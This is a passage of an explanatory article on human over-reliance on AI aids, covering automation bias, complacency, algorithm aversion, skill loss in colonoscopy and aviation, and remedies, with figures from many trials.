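# Over-reliance on AI: automation bias, deskilling and human autonomy

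## What counts as relying on AI too much

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or relying on the system more than its accuracy or one's own aims justify. A doctor who approves the software's mistaken reading of a scan over-relies on it in the first sense. A student who wants to learn to write but has a chatbot write every essay over-relies on it in the second sense, even if the essays are good. Researchers studied the problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

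Reliance is acting on an AI system's output instead of one's own judgement or other evidence, as a driver does when taking a turn suggested by a navigation app. It is not blameworthy in itself. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right. Cognitive offloading is reducing one's mental effort by handing a mental task to a tool or another person, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising the items. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with an aid, so the term does not cover people who never learned the task. Autonomy is the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them.

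### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. (In AI policy "misuse" usually means deliberate harm, such as fraud, but Parasuraman and Riley's sense requires no intent to harm.) Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who work alongside it, leaving them whatever tasks the machine does not do.

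False alarms are a common cause of disuse, because when faults are rare, even an accurate detector can give more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cases. It will give about ten false alarms for each real one. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will still miss the real faults.

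*Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004), describes real cases of both too much and too little reliance. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it. A survey in which people report trusting AI is therefore weak evidence that they over-rely on it. Lee and See emphasise calibration, which is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do.

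### When reliance pays

The best evidence that relying on AI can help comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious spots. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. False positives did not rise significantly, and the number of readings fell by 44%, from roughly two per woman to little more than one.

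That is heavy reliance, because the clinic dropped the second radiologist's reading for most of the women in the AI group based on a software score. If the software had led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours, these should have appeared later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result rules out a substantial increase. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how well the radiologists read mammograms without the software afterwards. Gains in detection have been smaller elsewhere. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening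 Mammography*, a Korean study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.01 without.

### When people ignore good advice

A trial from late 2023 became the standard example of the opposite failure, relying on AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in addition to their usual reference works. Graders marked the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

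Some of the doctors probably saw the right answers on their screens and dismissed them, but the comparison cannot establish this. The researchers had refined the prompt for the model's solo runs, whereas the doctors wrote their own prompts and may have received worse answers.

Doctors aided by AI have mostly done better in later trials. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the same cases but had 70 doctors paste the full text into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and could describe how it differed from the doctor's. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) showed doctors a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 on difficult kidney cases and counted how often their top three diagnoses included the right one.

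| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Everett and colleagues' results appear as ranges because they tested two orders of work (the score was higher when the AI went first) and reported two figures for the model alone. The last row uses a different measure from the others, so scores are comparable only within a row.

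Other groups have also found large gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which doctors first took a course on AI. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, those with a model then scored 71.4% and those without scored 42.6%. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases with a model and 32.4% without. The null result of 2023 is therefore no longer a fair summary of how chatbots affect doctors' performance. The gap between doctors using a model and the model alone has persisted, although in Everett and colleagues' trial it was small enough to be due to chance.

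The kidney trial shows that gap most clearly, because the doctors answered once before seeing the suggestion and once after. In 178 instances the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. The doctors switched to a correct answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in the other 93. Only 1 of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. That rate probably understates how often a bad suggestion changed a right answer, because the 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, and GPT-5 will have agreed with many of them.

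### A scoring rule

An invented example shows how the two failures combine. An aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. Its user accepts 6 of its 10 errors and catches the other 4, replacing each with the right answer. The user also rejects 9 of the aid's 90 correct answers and puts something wrong in their place. The pair is right in the 81 cases where the user accepted good advice and in the 4 where the user repaired bad advice, which makes 85. Since 81 is 90 minus 9, the sum can be written as a general rule:

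*pair's score = aid's score − correct advice rejected + wrong advice caught and corrected*

Here that is 90 − 9 + 4 = 85. Rejecting a wrong answer adds to the score only if the person replaces it with the right one. In a yes-or-no task this happens automatically, but a doctor who rightly doubts a diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

This user is a fair judge of the aid's answers, rejecting 40% of the wrong ones and only 10% of the right ones. The pair still does worse than the aid alone because right answers are nine times as common as wrong ones. In every 100 answers, the user rejects 9 right ones and only 4 wrong ones. To beat this aid, the user would have to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to reject a right one. The more accurate the aid, the harder it is for a person to improve the results by overruling it. With an aid that is right in 99 cases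 of 100, the ratio would have to exceed 99.

Now suppose a warning about over-reliance makes the user more suspicious. The user catches 7 of the 10 errors instead of 4, but rejects 18 correct answers instead of 9. Over-reliance falls by half, from 6 accepted errors to 3, yet the pair's score drops to 79, so less reliance is not always better. If the user still caught 4 errors but rejected only 2 correct answers, the pair would score 92, and the improvement would come entirely from telling good advice from bad.

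The rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they are not. If accepting one of the aid's errors did five times the harm of rejecting a correct answer, the original user's 6 accepted errors and 9 needless rejections would add up to 39 units of harm, compared with 50 for accepting every answer. The user's interference would then reduce the total harm, although it lowers the number of right answers.

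Trials in working clinics suggest that clinicians often fail to distinguish AI advice they should follow from advice they should reject. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a GPT-4o assistant at 16 Kenyan clinics. The assistant checked clinicians' typed notes and raised a red alert when it detected a serious problem. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly sound in about 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in most cases. Patients did not clearly benefit, since treatment failed for about 2% with or without the assistant.

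Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria drafted a care plan, read a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. A doctor on site saw the same patient independently. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) found in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* that the workers followed advice that matched the doctor's decisions only slightly more often than advice that did not. The doctor can be wrong, so this is an imperfect test of good and bad advice. Still, if people accept good and bad advice at nearly the same rate, telling them to trust the machine more or less will not help them tell the two apart.

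In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) proposes that this is easier for a radiologist because the AI's output takes less effort to check. A radiologist can look at the spot marked on a mammogram and see whether it deserves attention. Checking a suggested diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as reaching one unaided. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results on both sides.

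### The irony of automation

The scoring rule takes the user's skill as fixed, but Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automation itself changes it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, chiefly watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and knowledge of how the process behaves, and both fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal, which demands more skill than ordinary running.

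Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned their trade by running it by hand and still relied on that skill, which their successors would not have. The most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, because they need a human so rarely that operators no longer learn from the work itself. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless a manager was present.

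*Ironies of Automation* makes its argument with examples and includes little measurement of how fast skills fade. Researchers have only recently looked for the effect in users of AI, for instance among doctors who perform colonoscopies. Bainbridge also assumes that a person remains the fallback. In the kidney trial, the model outperformed the doctors on the hard cases. If machines eventually handle the exceptions better than people do, there is less reason to keep people in practice for them. Bainbridge's point holds where a human must still take over or answer for the result.

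### Three timescales

People can rely on AI too much in a single decision, over months of use, or over longer periods. In a single decision, the test is whether they accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of error among people who defer too readily: omissions, where they miss a problem the aid did not flag, and commissions, where they follow wrong advice despite available evidence against it. Over months, the test is what people can still do without the aid. Over longer periods, it is whether they still control their own choices by setting their own goals and acting on them, which cannot be judged from the accuracy of the AI's advice.

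A way of using AI that is good on one timescale can be harmful on another. The user in the example would raise today's score from 85 to 90 by accepting everything, but would get no practice catching errors. Even with a perfectly accurate aid, users could lose skills they wanted to keep, or let it make choices they would rather have made themselves.

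## How people come to accept a machine's mistakes

People often accept a machine's mistake because they never look at the evidence that would expose it. Some look at the evidence and side with the machine anyway. In the 1990s, researchers used flight simulators to try to separate these two causes. Recent experiments with AI suggest a third cause, which is that users may look carefully but lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

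### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system so little that people miss its failures or notice them late. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with volunteers on a flight simulator, who steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor at the same time. The monitor was supposed to detect and fix faults, but it occasionally missed one and the volunteer had to step in. Volunteers caught 33% of these failures when the monitor's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low. In a further experiment, people who had only the engine monitor to watch caught nearly all of its failures.

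Anyone watching the engine monitor could easily see the failures. But the volunteers had to steer and manage fuel constantly, and the monitor usually required no action. If it behaved the same way for minutes, nothing drew their attention back to it.

People may check a more reliable aid less often because each check takes time from other work and is less likely to find a failure. Suppose one aid fails 10 times in 1,000 cases and its user catches 82% of the failures, leaving about 2 undetected. A better aid fails only 4 times, but its user checks less and catches 33%, leaving almost 3 undetected, which is slightly worse. If the better aid failed only once, the outcome would improve even if the user never checked it.

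Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. A person who divides attention sensibly between three tasks will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them goes wrong. An experimenter who calls that person complacent must show that they looked less often than the risk justified, and a count of missed failures cannot show this.

### Omission and commission errors

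*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured omission errors (missing what the aid did not flag) and commission errors (following its wrong advice). Eighty students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button at points along a map and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

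Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid wrong | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| Total | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aided students missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, while unaided students missed 0.18. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (The last figure for the unaided group is what remains after subtracting its other scores from its total.)

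Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999 and wrote in their abstract that students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aided students did better, because they gave 11 more correct responses when the aid was right and only 6 fewer when it was wrong. The experiment shows that an aid can introduce new errors and still improve the overall result. But if the only events that could crash the plane had been those on which the aid failed, it would have done more harm than good.

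Students who had the aid guessed, on average, that it caught about 81% of events, when it caught 94%. Their low trust in the aid overall evidently did not make them check each instruction. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

### Not looking or not believing

Errors of omission are easy to explain as lapses of attention, but errors of commission are more puzzling because the gauges that contradicted the aid were on the same screen. The students may have acted without looking at the gauges, or they may have looked and discounted what they saw.

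To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios in which a computer and gauges disagreed, for example about which aircraft engine was failing. The scenarios stated how reliable each source was, so nobody could overlook the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages for the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't look at the other instruments.

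This is suggestive, but the written scenarios stated each source's reliability, which removed one reason to defer to the computer. In a cockpit, people have to judge reliability for themselves. When one source recommended stopping a car or shutting down a reactor and the other recommended doing nothing, students also tended to favour the one that recommended acting. The simulator's aid always told students to do something, so some of their commission errors may have reflected this preference for action more than trust in a machine.

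In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced commission errors partly to people's failure to take in other information and partly to their belief that the aid had better judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that complacency and automation bias both stem from how people direct their attention. In their account, a person who trusts an aid pays less attention to the raw information, and this habit grows stronger the longer nothing goes wrong. They also allowed that people may look at a gauge without taking in what it shows. This lets the theory cover cases where people were looking at the evidence, but makes it harder to refute.

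In Skitka's experiment, the aided students steered no better than the unaided ones. This result fits the theory poorly, because they should have steered better if the aid had freed attention for other work.

### When looking is not enough

People can check a gauge at a glance, but they may need expertise to check an AI system's answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each screen showed one table and one figure to check, with the reporting rules below, and participants had nothing else to watch.

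Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. When finding the error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent about as long on screens with wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on those with right ones (55). Many looked at the evidence and did not know what it meant, so competition for attention cannot explain these results.

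People who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors, though this finding comes from fewer than half of the participants, whose attitudes Beck and colleagues had measured a week earlier. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no difference to later answers, perhaps because three examples are too few to learn how reliable an aid is.

Expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but experts still accept some of it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among the least experienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the most experienced.

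Doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, doctors given sound advice scored 84.9%, while those given flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. The share of correct top diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower in the group given flawed advice.

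No group in that trial worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of help from good advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* has the same problem. Clinicians in that study were right in 62.5% of cases when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it did not. Part of that difference may arise because the cases the software gets wrong are also harder for people.

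*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the harm. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI system. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI corrected an expert who had been on the wrong side.

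The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but it turned slightly more threshold decisions from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some of the 38 reversals may have happened without the AI, since people vary when they estimate the same image twice and nobody repeated the task unaided to measure this. The 7% is based on all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts deferred to the AI when it was wrong. There were 19 reversals in the half of the study with time pressure and 19 in the half without, but the estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

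*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from three visible features, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was good or bad, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. For rounds with bad advice alone, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

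Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of the time) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), whereas the public barely distinguished the two. The cadets' response is what well-calibrated trust should look like, but it is less clear that military training produced it. The cadets were better at the task from the start (77% correct in practice, against 52% for the public), although the statistical model adjusts for this. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public, and were not randomly assigned to West Point.

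Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how often people defer to AI in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics, where a computer classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But the result mainly rules out wholesale copying, because a doctor who occasionally accepted a bad suggestion would barely change the notes as a whole.

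### Do people distrust algorithms too much?

Many researchers have worried about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement even when the algorithm is more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' study, who scored well below the model they were using, may be an example.

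In numerical tasks, researchers can measure how far people move towards advice:

*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

The weight people give to advice measures how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found that their experts gave the AI a weight of about 0.44 in a statistical model of their final estimates. They compare this with a typical figure of about 0.3 for advice in general, which suggests that the experts were not especially averse to the machine.

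Rosbach and colleagues call the pull towards the AI's figure an anchoring effect, meaning that seeing a number draws people's judgement towards it. Some of that pull is sensible, because if two independent estimates are equally accurate, giving each a weight of 0.5 is usually better than relying on either alone. But the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when they were poor, though less strongly, which is better evidence of bias.

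Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. Only about half of the advice was correct, so they would mean people rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, and their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. People who were right at first and then received matching advice therefore seem to have been counted as rejecting it.

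Even so, aversion does exist, and it does not cancel out automation bias. The same person can dismiss good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so how influenced a student felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped.

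### Which remedies work

Telling people to be careful achieves little. Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students using the same flight simulator. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Students who were taught about automation bias, its two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This teaching did not reduce omissions, perhaps because no message appears when the student needs to remember the lesson. Training showed a similar limit among the doctors who took the AI course, but their trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the course helped at all.

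A second person did not help either, as Skitka's pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so the comparison is realistic for a busy cockpit but doesn't show whether a colleague with no other duties would catch more errors. The result matters for laws that rely on human supervision of AI, since the supervisor usually has other work to do.

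Results on accountability are mixed. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues found no such effect from imposed accountability, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not change accuracy. The bonus was small, and no payment would help participants who lacked the necessary knowledge.

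The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people accept a machine's mistakes. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and these participants let more errors through. They also overturned fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A designer who wants people to catch more errors should make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it, but should expect more needless corrections.

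Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to give users something to check. The pathologists saw which cells the AI had counted and examples illustrating its reasoning, yet they still made errors by following it. No group worked without the explanations, so the explanations may have prevented some mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared explanations alone with designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them make their own decision before seeing the AI's. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with explanations alone, but they still accepted some, and they liked the designs less.

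People who decide before seeing the machine's answer have their own to compare with it, but they may also cling to theirs when the machine is right. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors scored higher when the AI gave its assessment first. The best order therefore depends on how accurate the aid is and on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

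## How skills weaken when AI does the work

A person who performs worse after losing access to an AI system may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may be making less effort. Studies often call all three deskilling, although the term fits only the first. The distinction is important because a doctor who has lost a skill needs retraining, whereas one who is making less effort may recover as soon as the result matters.

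To show that people have lost a skill, researchers need to know how well those people performed before using the aid and how well they perform without it once they have had time to readjust to working alone. If researchers test them only once, right after removing the aid, they cannot tell lost ability from a lapse in effort.

### How an aid displaces practice

Offloading a task to AI weakens a skill mainly by removing the practice that maintained it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat skill as a stock. Next month's skill is what remains of today's plus what new practice and training add. If people lost a tenth of their remaining skill each month and did nothing to renew it, they would have 73% left after three months. The loss can go unnoticed because performance with the aid stays high.

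Autopilots took over most of airline pilots' manual flying decades ago. In 2014, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying mostly held up, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Research on other skills shows a similar pattern. According to Gan and Gan, unused cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. This is a reason for concern about AI, because most of the work people give chatbots is cognitive.

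Long experience does not seem to stop pilots' manual flying skills from weakening when they stop practising. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing, and recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. This is a correlation, and pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways, but it fits the idea that skills need regular practice to maintain.

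### A fall in detection in Poland

The most discussed evidence on AI and skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopies by the adenoma detection rate, the share in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

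*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of a procedure determined whether AI was used, so the doctors kept doing some procedures without it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their adenoma detection rate in unaided procedures fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

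Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) were about 31% lower after AI was introduced. The odds ratio was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89, so the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of 11% to 47%.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas.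 Doctors usually find more when they inspect for longer, but the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, so we cannot tell whether they hurried.

The patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

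The colonoscopies done with AI give a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, also below the 28.4% they had managed before AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI helped and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. A busier schedule, healthier patients or a general loss of vigilance caused by the AI could have lowered detection whether or not doctors were using AI that day.

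Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to question trials that compare aided with unaided colonoscopy. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, these trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors' skills have declined. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI before.

The fall was also uneven, with the largest drops at the two centres that started with the highest rates, 29.4% and 39.7%. This may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the missing detections. The men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

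The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the detection rate, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, but they were too rare for the study to reveal a fall of a fifth. This weakens a common objection, reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that genuine skill loss should also have reduced both numbers and that neither fell significantly.

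Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the abilities of such experienced doctors would hardly change in three months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma so quickly. They may have become used to seeing marks on the screen and searched less actively on days without them. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused when the aid is off. They have since called their work "hypothesis-generating".

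### No clear loss in Norway or Japan

A larger Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this increase almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors.

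Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others showed no significant change.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
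|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Poland | Norway | Japan |
| Unaided procedures | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
| When doctors worked unaided after AI arrived | On days between AI use, for three months | After the AI was gone | In rooms without AI, over three years |
| Unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% (experienced doctors) | No decline |

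The Norwegian result is consistent with a modest decline. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio after the AI's removal was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that interval, their detection rate would have fallen from about 28% to 23%, almost as large a drop as in Poland. The two studies' intervals also overlap. And because the Norwegian researchers did not count polyps under 5 mm, they would have missed a decline limited to those.

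The AI did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection even while it was on (26.7%), so they may never have depended on it. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists for *When AI Meets Expertise* and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using such a system because its false alarms distracted them. Doctors who ignore an aid in this way keep practising the skill themselves. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did find more with AI, but their first and last phases were an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

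Timing may explain why the two studies' results differ. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would point to a lapse in attention more than a loss of ability, but nobody has followed the same doctors through both conditions.

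The Japanese study is reassuring about long use but has its own weaknesses. All its doctors worked at a centre that used AI, so we do not know how much they would have improved without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI were on the research team. (The editorial also links the Polish decline especially to less experienced doctors, although all the doctors in the Polish study were experienced.) A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients examined without AI may instead have had more disease, despite the researchers' efforts to match the groups.

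### Giving up after the chatbot is gone

Experiments with chatbots can randomly assign people to use AI, which the colonoscopy studies did not do when they looked for skill loss. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. People in the AI groups could consult GPT-5, which the researchers had supplied with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". After several problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

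| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

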